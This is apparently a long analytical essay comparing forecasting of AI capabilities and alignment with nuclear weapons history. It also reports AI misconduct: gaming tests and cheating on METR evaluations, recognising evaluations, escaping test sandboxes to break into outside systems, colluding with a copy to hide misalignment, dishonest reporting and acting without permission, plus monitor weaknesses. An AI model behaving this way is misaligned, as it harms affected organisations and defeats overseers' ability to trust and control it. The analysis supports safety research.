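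Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo argue in *Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?* (2023) that most of these jumps come from how researchers mark the answers. Suppose an answer has L digits, the model gets each digit right with probability p, and a single mistake makes the whole answer wrong. If the mistakes are independent, the model gets the whole answer right with probability pᴸ. The table shows how this probability changes as p improves steadily.

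| Chance that each digit is right | Average wrong digits in a 5-digit answer | Whole 5-digit answer right | Whole 10-digit answer right |
|---|---|---|---|
| 40% | 3 | 1% | 0.01% |
| 60% | 2 | 8% | 0.6% |
| 80% | 1 | 33% | 11% |
| 90% | 0.5 | 59% | 35% |
| 95% | 0.25 | 77% | 60% |

The second column shows gradual progress throughout, though someone who looked only at the last column would think the model had suddenly learned to do sums.

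They tested this explanation on models of the GPT-3 family. When they counted wrong digits instead of wrong answers, the jumps in multiplication and addition disappeared. When they used more test questions, even the small models scored slightly better than chance. In BIG-Bench, a large public collection of tests, they found that more than 92 per cent of the claimed emergent abilities appeared under two marking schemes, both of which give no partial credit. They also produced artificial jumps in image-processing networks by choosing a harsh enough measure.

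Wei and colleagues had already considered part of this objection. They found that on six of the BIG-Bench tasks the loss improved while the scores were still close to chance, but they could not predict from this the scale at which the scores would rise. Quanta Magazine reports that other scientists do not think Schaeffer's team has fully dispelled the idea of emergence.

Schaeffer's team is persuasive about the arithmetic, and its work gives some hope that finer measurements can reveal a jump in advance. However, all-or-nothing marking is often the right way to judge an ability in use, since a program with one wrong character may not run. People who worry about dangerous abilities need to know when an AI will complete the whole task. To predict this from gradual progress, a forecaster has to know the task's steps and measure the success rate at each beforehand.

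The way answers are marked does not fully explain why abilities appear suddenly. *Emergent Capabilities Arise Randomly from Learning Sparse Attention Patterns* (2026) examines models of five sizes, from 14 million to 410 million parameters, with ten training runs at each size that differed only in their random starting weights. At a given size, the model learned a task reliably in some runs and failed completely in others. Larger models were more likely to succeed. The abilities appeared sharply, when a model learned to connect the relevant parts of its input.

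A forecaster could then at best give the odds for a single training run, much as the physicists could give the odds that a stray neutron would start the chain reaction too early. The average over many runs would look smooth even if performance jumped in each one, and a developer usually trains its largest model only once.

One small study suggests that watching a model's internal components might give better forecasts. In *Capability Emergence Can Be Forecast*, Howe (2026) trained 30 small language models with identical settings and predicted when each would learn to continue a repeated pattern. He watched for a component that attends to the previous token, which a model needs before it can do this. The order in which the models developed the component almost perfectly matched the order in which they learned the ability (a rank correlation of 0.977), and the warning typically came about 15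 per cent of the training run in advance.

In a second experiment, Howe used an artificial language in which that component was useful for another reason, and blocked the models from learning the ability. The component still appeared in all ten runs, so predicting the ability from it alone gave ten false alarms. A rule that combined it with other parts of the mechanism gave none. The study is a preprint by one author about very small models, and he limits its claims to abilities whose mechanism researchers already know. But his method comes closer to predictive mastery than fitting a curve does, because it uses an understanding of how the ability forms.

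### Forecasting scores on particular tasks

In 2025 and 2026 researchers tried to forecast task scores directly, with mixed results. *Scaling Laws Are Unreliable for Downstream Tasks* (Lourie, Hu and Cho, 2025) re-examined 46 tasks that an earlier team had used to argue that performance scales reliably. Only 18 (39 per cent) improved smoothly enough to extrapolate. On the rest, scores fell as models improved, rose and then fell, jumped suddenly, varied too erratically to fit a curve, or showed no trend.

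Small changes in the experiment could also change the results. On a test of common-sense questions, one team's models followed a clean trend, while another team's alternately improved and got worse. On other tasks, which of two training datasets looked better depended on the text used to measure the loss.

The 39 per cent figure depends on the tasks and models in one study. Lourie and his co-authors say that better techniques may overcome the difficulty, and they point out that neural networks were once notoriously hard to train.

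*Why Has Predicting Downstream Capabilities of Frontier AI Models with Scale Remained Elusive?* (2024) identifies one reason that scores on multiple-choice tests are hard to predict. A model that gives the right option a probability of 40 per cent will choose it if the three wrong options get 20 per cent each, but not if one of them gets 45 per cent. The loss on the right option is the same in both cases, so to predict the score, a forecaster must also predict how the model divides the remaining probability among the wrong options.

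Other results are more encouraging. *Revisiting the Scaling Properties of Downstream Metrics in Large Language Model* (2025) reports that scores on several popular benchmarks change predictably as the training budget grows, and proposes a law that predicts them directly from the budget, without using the loss. *Neural Neural Scaling Laws* (2026) uses a neural network to forecast accuracy. Given a model's accuracy so far and its losses on individual tokens, the network predicted later accuracy on 66 tasks with an average error of about 2 percentage points, compared with about 3.6 points for conventional fitted curves. It also worked on model families that were not in its training data.

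These forecasts could help a developer plan a training run. But they mostly concern benchmarks on which models already make measurable progress, and an average error of 2 points across 66 tasks could include large errors on a few of them. The neural forecaster is also itself another system that nobody can fully explain. *Prescriptive Scaling Reveals the Evolution of Language Model Capabilities* (2026) surveys the field and still describes laws for task performance as much noisier and less reliable than laws for loss. It also mentions evidence that training on the test tasks can make scores look more predictable, so some of the regularity may come from such training.

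Lourie, Cho and colleagues (2026), in *Small-Scale Experiments*, offer a way to reconcile these findings. They show that scaling laws hold even for models with only 4 million parameters if researchers carefully tune settings such as the size of each adjustment to the weights. They found no law when they tried 4 combinations of settings at each model size, a rough one with 64, and an accurate one with 256. Some earlier failures may therefore reflect poor tuning.

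They also rely on a finding that models trained on the same data to the same loss tend to have the same capabilities, even if nobody knew beforehand what those capabilities would be. If this holds widely, loss is a better guide to capability than the irregular scores suggest. A developer could then predict that two models will be equally capable, and perhaps choose the cheaper one. But somebody would still have to train and test one of them to find out what they can do.

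### A steady index and a sudden score

The record since 2024 contains both smooth trends and jumps. Epoch AI's Capabilities Index combines the results of many benchmarks into a single score. In *AI capabilities progress has sped up*, Epoch estimates that the best score has grown by about 15 points a year since April 2024, and its September 2026 update puts the rate at about 14. OpenAI's GPT-5 scored 150 in August 2025. Growth of 15 points a year from there predicts a score of 166 in September 2026, and GPT-6 Astra, released that month, scored 167. The test is not quite fair, because the 15-point estimate uses data up to the end of 2025. Still, few forecasts of the bomb's yield were as accurate.

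A forecaster who started earlier would have done worse. According to Epoch AI, the index rose nearly twice as fast after April 2024 as before, so the old rate was about 8 points a year. GPT-4 scored about 126 in March 2023, and extending the old rate from there gives roughly 153 for September 2026, which is 14 points too low. The trend was steady before the change and has been since, but nothing in the earlier scores showed that the rate would increase.

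Scores on ARC-AGI-3, by contrast, have risen sharply. This benchmark consists of unfamiliar interactive puzzles, all of which people can solve. When the ARC Prize Foundation released it in March 2026, the best AI score was about 0.5 per cent. Claude Opus 5 reached 30 per cent in July, and GPT-6 Astra reached 62.7 per cent in September. At its usual rate, the Capabilities Index would have risen by only about 7 points over those six months.

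The Foundation also tested GPT-6 Astra with different software connecting it to the puzzles, including features OpenAI had designed for managing long tasks, and the model scored 99.9 per cent. The lower score is the fairer comparison with earlier models, but the gap matters for forecasting because a law based on parameters, data and computation does not account for the software that people later build around a model.

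An average score can rise smoothly even when scores on individual tasks jump suddenly. In an average over 100 tasks, for example, the score on each task might stay at zero until a model masters it and then jump to 100 per cent. If models master one new task a month, the average rises by one point a month. A forecaster can then confidently predict that models will master twelve more tasks in the next year without knowing which twelve. Epoch AI's index is more complicated, but it can be smooth for the same reason.

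To prepare the right safeguards, developers need to know which tasks a model will get better at next, and they can't learn this from a forecast of its total score. A model that gains a few points by translating better poses different risks from one that gains them by breaking into computer networks.

### How much, but not why

The form of the 2022 law has some theory behind it, but its numbers had to come from experiments. Hoffmann and colleagues derived the law's three terms from three sources of error, and results about simpler systems suggested that both exponents might be about one half. Their fit gave 0.34 and 0.28. With an exponent of one half, four times as many parameters would halve the size term, but with 0.34, halving it takes almost eight times as many.

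The physicists at Los Alamos also relied on measured numbers, but they could use equations to calculate from them how a different kind of object, a bomb, would behave. A scaling law only predicts the loss of a large model from the losses of small ones.

*A Limit Theory of Foundation Models* (2026) attempts to explain both scaling laws and emergence mathematically. Lourie, Hu and Cho think that such a theory should explain "exactly the cases in which scaling is unpredictable". Until a theory does this, developers will learn that a trend has failed only when a new model departs from it.

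Even a perfect forecast of a language model's capability would not predict its alignment. The model lowers its loss by predicting the next word accurately, whether the writer is a fraudster or an honest person. It needs to model both well, and we cannot tell from the loss which of them it will resemble when someone gives it a task.

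## What tests of AI systems show

Because loss does not predict alignment, developers have to run a model and watch how it behaves. They can do this cheaply, thousands of times, and in September 2026 the results led OpenAI to shelve a planned release. But the tests justify less confidence than one would expect from their number, because a model, unlike a bomb, may behave differently when it is being tested.

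### Models that recognise a test

Evaluation awareness is an AI system's recognition that it is being tested. Models learn from text that includes many descriptions of AI tests, and test scenarios often contain clues, such as invented companies or oddly convenient chances to misbehave. A model that behaves well only when it recognises a test will pass but may still do harm in use.

In September 2025 OpenAI and Apollo Research, an organisation that tests models for deception, reported the results of a study of covert rule-breaking. During an experimental training run, evaluation awareness, or a model's recognition that it is being tested, rose from 2 to 20.6 per cent. The researchers looked for signs of it in the model's chain of thought, the reasoning it writes out before it answers. They also found that models broke rules less often when they recognised a test, so training that seemed to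 reduce rule-breaking might have partly taught the models to spot tests. The increase was measured in only one run, and a model may recognise a test without writing so.

Awareness at that level would distort a measured rate of misbehaviour only slightly. Suppose a model breaks the rules in 1 per cent of the situations it takes to be real, and never when it recognises a test. Testers would measure a rate of 0.98 per cent if the model recognised 2 per cent of tests, 0.79 per cent if it recognised 20.6 per cent, and 0.05 per cent if it recognised 95 per cent. The upward trend in awareness is therefore more worrying than the figure itself. Awareness may also be higher than average in scenarios that test for serious misbehaviour, because these are probably the hardest to make realistic.

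Even if a model never recognised that it was being tested, developers would still have to judge whether the test resembled real use, as missile engineers had to. OpenAI acknowledged in a September 2026 essay that models increasingly work in situations unlike their training, and that it can be hard to be sure how they will act in them.

### Three answers from one test

METR, a non-profit that measures what AI systems can do, had a different problem when it tested OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol in June 2026. METR reports a "50% time horizon", the time a person would need for tasks that the model completes half the time. eWeek's *METR Test Finds OpenAI GPT-5.6 Sol’s Long-Task Score Hinges on Scoring Rules* (2026) cautions that this is not how long the model runs. The test had more than 100 coding tasks that take people between a few minutes and a day, according to Transformer's *GPT-5.6 cheats so much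 its testers couldn’t measure it*.

Sol cheated more often than any other public model METR (2026) had tested with the same software. METR defines cheating as exploiting bugs in the test environment or using a strategy the task forbids. In one task, for example, Sol extracted hidden source code that revealed the expected answer. The estimate of Sol's time horizon depended on how METR scored such attempts.

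| Treatment of cheating | 50% time horizon | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Counted as failure (METR's usual method) | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Discarded | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Counted as success | over 270 hours | not reported |

The highest estimate is about 24 times the lowest. The usual method, which counts cheating as failure, may understate the model's ability, because a model that cheats might have been able to do the task honestly. Counting cheating as success credits the model with work it did not do. Discarding those attempts left METR with no data on several of the longest and most informative tasks, so the upper limit rose to more than five years of full-time work.

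Scientists also disagreed about Trinity's yield for decades, but the yield was a definite amount of energy, whereas Sol's time horizon has no definite value until somebody decides what counts as completing a task. METR regards none of its three figures for the time horizon as robust. It reasonably concluded that Sol was not significantly beyond the best existing models at software and research, but it based this on other scores that OpenAI had shared and on the long-term trend rather than on those figures.

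METR found Sol's misbehaviour reassuring in one respect. Sol cheated and concealed things fairly openly, and OpenAI noticed, which suggested that OpenAI would also notice worse misbehaviour. If a later model showed much less misbehaviour, METR might become more worried, because that model might have learned to avoid detection. OpenAI had already reported Sol's attempts to get another copy of itself to hide evidence of misalignment.

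Passing a test is evidence of alignment if an aligned model is more likely to pass than one that hides its faults. Suppose there is an 80 per cent chance that training has made a model better aligned and a 20 per cent chance that it has taught the model to hide its faults. If both kinds of model would pass nine times in ten, a pass leaves those chances unchanged. If the aligned kind would still pass nine times in ten but the hiding kind only half the time, a pass raises the chance of real alignment to about 88 per cent.

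GPT-6 Astra, which followed Sol, raised this question within months. OpenAI reports that in a simulation based on more than 54,000 of its internal coding tasks, Astra received roughly half as many flags for more serious misaligned behaviour as Sol. The large sample reduces the role of chance, and tasks taken from ordinary work are probably harder to recognise as tests. However, OpenAI writes that the model's awareness of being tested limits what the results reveal about its behaviour elsewhere.

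### Tests that reached real systems

In July 2026 OpenAI was testing how well several of its models could find and exploit security flaws. It had reduced the models' usual safeguards and expected other controls to isolate them from the internet. The models got around those controls, as OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) describes. They broke into parts of OpenAI's research network and into the systems of Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and data for other developers. They also entered other outside systems, including one belonging to a customer of the cloud company Modal Labs, according to Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026).

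OpenAI had some warning. On 27 June a monitoring tool detected suspicious activity, and staff traced it to agents (AI systems that carry out tasks by themselves) using an improvised message board to move through the network. The staff on call decided the evaluation could continue. According to CyberScoop, the behaviour had appeared in OpenAI's research environment more than two months before the break-in, and the company concluded that alignment had failed as much as security had. OpenAI's monitoring tool detected the trouble but staff misjudged how serious it was, whereas the instruments at Oak Ridge had missed the xenon problem altogether.

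Anthropic then searched its own records and found that its Claude models had done something similar. Its *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026), published on 30 July, describes three incidents in which a model reached the internet during a test and gained unauthorised access to a real organisation's systems. Nolan (2026) reports in Fortune that here too the test environment should have been isolated.

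According to the law firm Lowenstein Sandler, the review found six affected runs among the 141,006 in which a model could have reached the internet, or about one in 23,500. At that rate, a thousand runs would have had about a 4 per cent chance of including an affected one, and a million would include about 43. The rate is a poor guide to the future, though, because the six runs came from only three incidents, and a single mistake in setting up a test can affect many runs at once.

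Both companies wrongly expected their tests to stay contained. Castle Bravo is a closer nuclear parallel than Trinity because the test itself did the harm there too. The AI incidents did far less damage, but they show that testing a more capable system carries more risk.

### What developers can learn from cheap tests

Developers can repeat AI tests far more often than weapons designers could repeat nuclear tests. The runs in Anthropic's review alone outnumber all American nuclear tests by about 140 to one. If a model completed 54,000 independent and realistic tasks without a failure, its developer could be 95 per cent confident that its failure rate on such tasks was below one in 18,000. After ten successful nuclear tests, a weapons designer could be equally confident only that the failure rate was below about one in four.

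Tests have also changed what companies do. OpenAI had planned to release GPT-6.1 Astra in October 2026 but dropped the plan after internal testing. Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, told the Wall Street Journal, in an interview quoted in thezvi's blog post *Astra 6.1 Pulled As Insufficiently Aligned*, that the model was worse than GPT-6 Astra in two ways: it was more often dishonest about what it had done, and it went ahead with tasks without asking permission, sometimes using outside tools when that might be unsafe.

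This is good evidence that the tests can find real faults before the public encounters them. It also shows that the result was hard to predict. OpenAI had just reported that Astra was better than Sol at staying within its authorised scope, so anyone extending that trend would have expected GPT-6.1 to be better still.

OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) describes another of the company's models, which was designed to work for long periods. When employees tried it out, it failed in ways that no existing evaluation covered. The company paused access, turned the failures into new tests, improved the model's alignment and added monitoring, then restored limited access. This is a good argument for gradual release, as long as someone can still correct the problem after each failure.

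AI systems can help correct failures. Anthropic reported in August 2026 that its automated researchers, AI systems that do research tasks, had mitigated all ten failures it set them to work on. These failures were already known, so the result is weaker evidence that such systems can find unsuspected ones.

Models can also test the barriers around other models. In September an OpenAI research model used a configuration error to gain limited internet access, and the company paused the training of its most capable models. During the pause it set teams of agents to break out of their restricted environments. The agents found previously unknown flaws, which OpenAI fixed, and training resumed on 1 October with no internet access, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026). In a separate review, METR and Redwood Research, another AI safety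 organisation, found further weaknesses, including one that could have let agents hide hundreds of their actions from monitoring. OpenAI said it had repaired all the weaknesses that affected the safeguards it used, but the reviewers had not verified this.

Having today's best model attack a barrier is a demanding test of whether the barrier can hold that model. Passing the test is much weaker evidence that the barrier can hold the next model, which may find a flaw that all earlier attackers missed.

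### Looking inside the model

Interpretability researchers try to explain how a model produces its behaviour, and their work might eventually give developers the theory they lack. A model processes text as long lists of numbers. Researchers look for patterns in those numbers that accompany a particular idea, then strengthen or suppress a pattern to see whether the model's output changes. If it does, that is some evidence that the pattern helps cause the behaviour.

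Researchers could reduce the problem of evaluation awareness if they found the pattern that accompanies a model's recognition of a test. They could then suppress the pattern and measure the model's behaviour again, without relying on what the model writes about whether it is being tested. They would still need to check that they had found the whole mechanism and had not disturbed anything else.

OpenAI has begun to let outsiders do such work on its models. According to thezvi's *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, it signed agreements with four independent assessors on 16 November 2026. One of them, the interpretability company Goodfire, will place researchers inside OpenAI to monitor and debug training runs.

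Debugging is closer to what the physicists did at Hanford after the reactor stopped than to what Fermi did in Chicago, but even at Hanford they could calculate how much xenon they had to overcome. An equivalent prediction about AI would require someone to examine a model's weights, say how the model would behave in a situation nobody had tried, and be right repeatedly. Howe's forecasts of when small models would learn to continue a repeated pattern come close to this for one simple ability. Honesty is much harder to forecast because researchers have no comparable account of the components that produce it.

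### Safety cases before training

Engineers in other dangerous industries also have to combine many kinds of incomplete evidence. These industries have historically used safety cases, as Feakins, Habli and Morgan (2026) note in *Clear, Compelling Arguments*. *Safety cases for frontier AI* (2024) divides a safety case into objectives, arguments, evidence and scope. For a training run, the objective might be to keep the chance of a break-in below a stated limit. The argument might be that the model has no route to the internet and that monitors would stop an attempt. The evidence would include the results of attacks on the network isolation and the monitors, and the scope would be that model in that environment.

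On 29 September 2026 OpenAI proposed guidelines for making such a case before and during reinforcement learning, the stage of training that rewards a model for completing tasks well. The Indian Express' *How OpenAI plans to make training AI models safer* describes the main requirements:

- Developers should remove training tasks that reward cheating, and penalise models that exploit the test environment.
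- They should track how often a model recognises a test, and set a level of awareness that blocks further progress.
- The automated graders that assign rewards should not see the model's chain of thought, since a model might otherwise learn to hide its reasoning.
- Monitors should be able to pause a run automatically, and investigators should have records that nobody can alter.

OpenAI would also record dissenting views and require approval from senior leaders, including its chief scientist and head of safety. By November, OpenAI said in *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) that it had introduced safety cases and now required a safety review before a model could move from research to internal use or from internal use to public release.

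In its September proposal, the company called safety cases an "aspirational north star" and said it is hard to make them as rigorous for AI as for aviation or nuclear power, because each new level of capability brings new complexity. In November it wrote that it could not yet fully rely on alignment to prevent harm, so it relied heavily on containment during research. Both are admissions that the company cannot fully predict how its systems will behave.

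The blogger thinks OpenAI's full list would be a great improvement but still not a safety case for a sufficiently advanced system. One objection is that the list covers only risks somebody has thought to include, a weakness it shares with the weapons laboratories' ratio of margin to uncertainty. Another is that an attempt to misbehave should count as an incident even if a safeguard prevents it.

Apollo Research will spend four months inside OpenAI examining a central part of the argument. It will assess whether training rewarded models for subverting safeguards, whether strong tests can provoke subversion, whether models have tried it during internal use, and whether monitors would detect the reasoning behind it. If a model can plan subversion without leaving detectable reasoning, a clean record in tests and internal use is much weaker evidence, so favorable answers to these questions should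 not count as four independent safeguards.

### The standard for nuclear plants

Stuart Russell, a computer scientist at the University of California, Berkeley, wants a stricter standard with legal force. In a statement on the US Senate's website, he argues that developers should have to demonstrate rigorously to regulators that their systems are safe. In *We could coexist with superintelligent AI. But we don’t understand the risks* (2025), he says that if one in ten million is an acceptable annual chance of a nuclear meltdown, an acceptable chance of human extinction must be between one in 100 million and one in a billion. He concludes that AI systems are "100,000 to a million times too dangerous".

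These figures are less precise than they appear. The journalist Tanit Koch reports Russell's figure for a meltdown as one in a million, ten times as high. The ratio also depends on the period over which the risk is measured. The same article quotes company leaders who put the chance of an AI catastrophe at between 10 and 25 per cent, and 10 per cent is at least ten million times Russell's limit. Russell's smaller ratio would follow if that 10 per cent were spread over a century, or about 0.1 per cent a year.

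A limit of one in 100 million on the annual chance of extinction is not extreme, because with about eight billion people alive, it amounts to an average of 80 deaths a year. Other fields accept higher odds when fewer people are at risk. The highest annual risk that industry routinely accepts from a single source is very roughly a 1 in 10,000 chance of one death, according to MIRI's *A Reliability Engineer Reviews Frontier AI Research* (2025). NASA accepts a 1 in 270 chance that a space mission will kill its crew.

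To be 95 per cent confident from experience alone that a nuclear reactor melts down no more than once in ten million years, operators would need about 30 million reactor-years without a meltdown. No operator could collect that much experience, so engineers calculate the rate from how often the parts fail. If a dangerous fault occurs once in ten years, and three independent safety systems each fail once in a hundred times, a fault will get past all three about once in ten million years (0.1 × 0.01³ = 10⁻⁷ a year).

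An AI developer could try the same calculation for its sandbox and monitors, but a capable model may look for ways around both, so their failures would not be independent. This is the main reason to doubt that anyone could meet Russell's standard soon. In practice, the standard would prohibit the most powerful systems until developers had a better theory or much stronger controls.

Khlaaf (2023), in *How AI Can Be Regulated Like Nuclear Energy*, objects that the comparison with nuclear risk rests on a hypothetical and unproven threat from AGI. That is a fair criticism of Russell's ratio, which needs an estimate of the danger. It is a weaker criticism of his demand for proof, because regulators don't have to show that a meltdown is likely before they ask a nuclear operator to show that it is unlikely.

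OpenAI has since moved some way towards Russell's position. Its chief executive, Sam Altman, and its president, Greg Brockman, want companies to prove that they have adequate safeguards before a model passes an agreed level of capability, according to InfoCom's *Η OpenAI προτείνει όρια και δικλίδες ασφαλείας για την υπερνοημοσύνη* (1 December 2026). They leave open who would enforce this. They would set the levels mainly by perplexity (e raised to the power of the loss), combined with other evaluations.

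Such a limit would use the quantity that developers forecast best, but that quantity is a crude measure of danger. The 2022 formula gives Chinchilla a perplexity of about 7.0, only slightly lower than Gopher's 7.3, although Chinchilla was clearly more capable. OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, accepts that perplexity is hard to compare between laboratories and doesn't reflect improvements from step-by-step reasoning. For the first level, the company proposes criteria based on whether people can still monitor what the models are doing, because it has found that monitoring gets harder as capability increases.

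## Forecasts of whether and when

Developers can test a system only after they have built it. To decide how soon they need better safeguards, they must also judge whether a more powerful system is possible and when somebody will build one, and for that they rely mostly on experts. Experts had a mixed record on atomic energy. In September 1933 Ernest Rutherford, the world's leading nuclear physicist, dismissed the prospect of getting power from atoms, and a little over nine years later Enrico Fermi had a reactor running.

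### Moonshine

Ernest Rutherford, the first to break up atomic nuclei by bombarding them, told the British Association that anyone who expected to use atomic energy "with the means at present at our disposal and with our present knowledge" was talking moonshine, according to *Nuclear Fission* (Badash, Hodes and Tiddens, 1986), a history of reactions to the discovery. The summary in *Nature* left out the qualification. Rutherford was right about the method he had in mind. When experimenters fired protons at lithium, only a tiny fraction hit a nucleus, and accelerating the protons took far more energy than the hits released. However, a biography also quotes him as believing that people were "not likely ever" to control atomic energy in a commercially valuable way, which proved wrong.

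Leo Szilard read about the speech in the London newspapers. In *Reminiscences*, a memoir transcribed from tape recordings, Szilard (1968) says that the idea of a neutron chain reaction came to him as he crossed a street. He applied for a patent in the spring of 1934 and later assigned it to the British Admiralty to keep it secret.

Leo Szilard didn't know which element could sustain a nuclear chain reaction. His first candidate was beryllium, which looked promising only because a published figure for the mass of helium was wrong. He wanted £2,000 to have somebody test all 92 elements, but couldn't raise it. In 1938 he investigated indium, found nothing useful and gave up. On 21 December he wrote to the Admiralty to withdraw his patent on the chain reaction.

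That same month, chemists in Berlin discovered fission. Szilard heard the news in January and cancelled his letter by telegram. His mistake is more worrying than Rutherford's, because he had believed in the chain reaction for five years and still lost hope in it just as others found the reaction it needed.

### Fermi's ten per cent

Early in 1939 Szilard asked Isidor Rabi to persuade Fermi to keep quiet about chain reactions. In Szilard's account, Fermi's first answer was "Nuts!" When Rabi asked why, Fermi said there was a remote possibility that splitting uranium released neutrons, which would make a chain reaction possible. Rabi asked what "remote" meant. Fermi said 10 per cent, and Rabi replied that 10 per cent is not remote "if it means that we may die of it".

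The story relies on what Szilard remembered many years later. If it is accurate, Fermi gave a low probability to something that he and others confirmed within weeks. On 3 March, Szilard and Walter Zinn saw the neutrons in an afternoon, using a gram of rented radium. Fermi's team and a French team also found them, and together the experiments showed that about two neutrons were released for each one absorbed, according to OSTI's *Leo Szilard*, a US government history.

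Fermi and Szilard then made the opposite mistake. After further experiments, they believed that a mixture of uranium and water would sustain a chain reaction, until a visitor, George Placzek, explained why it would not. Water absorbs neutrons, so they would have to use less of it, but then the uranium would absorb more neutrons without splitting.

*When Leo Szilard Saw the Future*, an essay on the If Anyone Builds It website, takes Fermi's "Nuts!" as a warning that even a great expert's first intuition is a poor guide to drastic change. It fairly asks what physical argument Fermi had for thinking a chain reaction so unlikely. But the essay also says Fermi wanted to publish the idea and lost the argument. In Szilard's account, Fermi agreed to wait, changed his mind after the French published, and got his way. The papers came out in April 1939.

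### A critical mass 77 times too small

By early 1940 physicists knew that uranium could release enough neutrons, but most of them saw no way to make a bomb. The estimate of "a pound or two" of uranium-235 that changed this came from a short calculation by Frisch and Peierls (1940), in *Frisch-Peierls Memorandum, March 1940*:

1. They assumed that almost every collision with a fast neutron would split the nucleus, and took the fission cross section to be 10 barns.
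2. In metal with a density of 15 grams per cubic centimetre, a neutron would then travel 2.6 centimetres on average before it hit a nucleus.
3. With 2.3 neutrons per fission and no scattering, the critical radius would be 0.8 times that distance, or 2.1 centimetres.
4. A sphere of that radius, about the size of a golf ball, would weigh 600 grams.

The correct figure is 46 kilograms, according to *Nuclear Science for the Manhattan Project & Comparison to Today's ENDF Data* (2021), a technical history by the Los Alamos physicist Mark Chadwick. The memorandum's estimate of 0.6 kilograms was therefore too low by a factor of 77.

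The main cause was that Frisch and Peierls overestimated the cross section, which is really about 1.2 barns, by a factor of 8.3. In their calculation the critical radius varies inversely with the cross section, and the mass with the cube of the radius, so this error alone would make the mass about 580 times too small. Other errors partly offset it. Frisch and Peierls assumed metal less dense than real uranium and slightly too few neutrons per fission, and they ignored scattering, which makes it harder for neutrons to escape.

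Frisch and Peierls may even have been lucky to use the wrong cross section, 10 barns. A 1939 paper that they knew included a measurement from which they could have inferred a value of about 0.4 barns, and Chadwick finds it strange that they seem to have missed it. With 0.4 barns, the same calculation would have given a critical mass of more than nine tons (0.6 kilograms × 25³), and they might have concluded that no aircraft could carry a bomb. *Comments on the Frisch-Peierls Estimate of the Critical Mass* (2024) argues that 10 barns was not an unreasonable choice at the time.

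Later estimates improved, though not steadily. The table gives Chadwick's figures for a bare sphere of uranium-235.

| Estimate | Critical mass (kg) | Compared with 46 kg |
|---|---|---|
| Frisch and Peierls, March 1940 | 0.6 | 77 times too low |
| MAUD committee, 1941, most likely | 9 | 5 times too low |
| MAUD committee, 1941, pessimistic | 43 | 7 per cent too low |
| US National Academy of Sciences, November 1941 | 2 to 100 | range includes it |
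| Breit and Oppenheimer, February 1942 | 5 | 9 times too low |
| Oppenheimer, April 1943 | 60 | 1.3 times too high |
| Bethe, 1943 | 83 | 1.8 times too high |

Some of the later accuracy was accidental. The physicists of 1943 still overestimated the cross section but underestimated the number of neutrons, and the two errors largely cancelled. Oppenheimer's formula gives 77 kilograms with his inputs, not 60.

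Cameron Reed, a physicist who has written extensively on the Manhattan Project, calls the memorandum's analysis "fundamentally sound" in *Revisiting the Frisch–Peierls Memorandum* (2024). Frisch and Peierls were right that a bomb was possible. Their covering note estimated the explosion at about 1,000 tons of dynamite, but the Hiroshima explosion was 13 times as large. Reed's *The Frisch-Peierls memorandum* (2025) adds that they foresaw the fallout and the strategy of deterrence. They wrote that if Germany had such a bomb, the only effective reply would be to threaten Germany with another.

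The 77-fold error mattered much more for predicting when a bomb could be built than whether it could. A forecast can be right that something is possible despite such an error and still be useless as a timetable. Frisch and Peierls thought that a plant with 100,000 separating tubes could produce 100 grams of uranium-235 a day, enough for a one-kilogram bomb every ten days. The same plant would need fifteen months to produce 46 kilograms.

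By October 1941 James Chadwick, who had discovered the neutron, was telling American visitors that an explosion was 99 per cent likely if somebody could supply pure uranium-235. Fermi's estimate of 10 per cent, made less than three years before, was for an earlier question, but expert confidence had still risen greatly.

### Yudkowsky's fire alarm

Yudkowsky drew on this history in his 2017 essay *There's No Fire Alarm for Artificial General Intelligence*. He argued against people who thought AGI was too far off to justify alignment work and who expected a clear signal when it came closer.

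Yudkowsky starts with a 1968 psychology experiment in which smoke filled a room where students were completing a questionnaire. Students who were alone reported the smoke 75 per cent of the time, but those sitting with two actors who ignored it did so only 10 per cent of the time. He thinks people hesitate because they don't want to look foolish. A fire alarm is weaker evidence of fire than smoke is, but it lets people leave without embarrassment. He expects many signs that AGI is coming, all of them open to dispute, but no signal that makes it socially safe to act on them.

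Experts will not supply one either, Yudkowsky argues, because a breakthrough they don't see how to achieve can feel equally distant whether it is fifty years away or two. Wilbur Wright told his brother in 1901 that powered flight was fifty years away, and they flew in 1903. Yudkowsky also cites Fermi's estimate of a 10 per cent chance of a chain reaction in uranium, which he restates as 90 per cent confidence that it was impossible. He says Fermi later put nuclear power fifty years off, but admits that he has lost the source. He also argues that anyone outside the leading project knows even less than its members, and that experts judge the difficulty by today's tools, although the eventual inventors will have better ones.

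Yudkowsky's best evidence about AI comes from a question he put to a panel of well-known researchers who agreed that AGI was very far off. He asked them to name the least impressive thing they were very confident AI could not do within two years. After a silence, two of them answered tentatively. One named emptying a dishwasher without breaking anything. The other predicted that no program would score 80 per cent on Winograd schemas, a test of working out what a pronoun refers to. The best score was then 50 to 60 per cent, and within months a program reached about 70 per cent. Yudkowsky concluded that people who couldn't say what was impossible in two years had no basis for confidence about the next ten or more.

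He also cites a survey of AI researchers led by Katja Grace. One group was asked when machines would be able to do every *task* better and more cheaply than people, and gave a median of 44 years. A different group was asked when machines could fully automate every *occupation*, and gave a median of 121 years. Commenters on the essay suggested an explanation for part of the gap. The second group had first answered questions about particular occupations, ending with one they expected to be automated especially late, and may have wanted their last answer to be consistent with the others. Even so, a 77-year difference between the answers to two similar questions is a good reason not to put much weight on either number.

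The essay is persuasive about uncertainty but doesn't show that AGI is near. Yudkowsky concedes that people also said "fifty years" sixty years beforehand, when they were right. His claim about social permission looks weaker than it did in 2017. Executives of leading AI companies now publicly discuss superintelligence and limits on its development, while forecasters still disagree by decades about when it will arrive.

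### Why famous mistakes mislead

The objection that famous wrong forecasts are a biased sample applies to Rutherford, Wright and Fermi. Badash and colleagues describe many forgotten forecasts that were too optimistic. In 1900 an American chemist wondered whether discs of radium would soon light bicycles. Newspapers predicted that an ounce of radium could drive a car around the world, and eminent British scientists spent the next two decades imagining what atomic energy would do for civilisation. Rutherford was still sceptical in 1914, and nothing proved him wrong for years.

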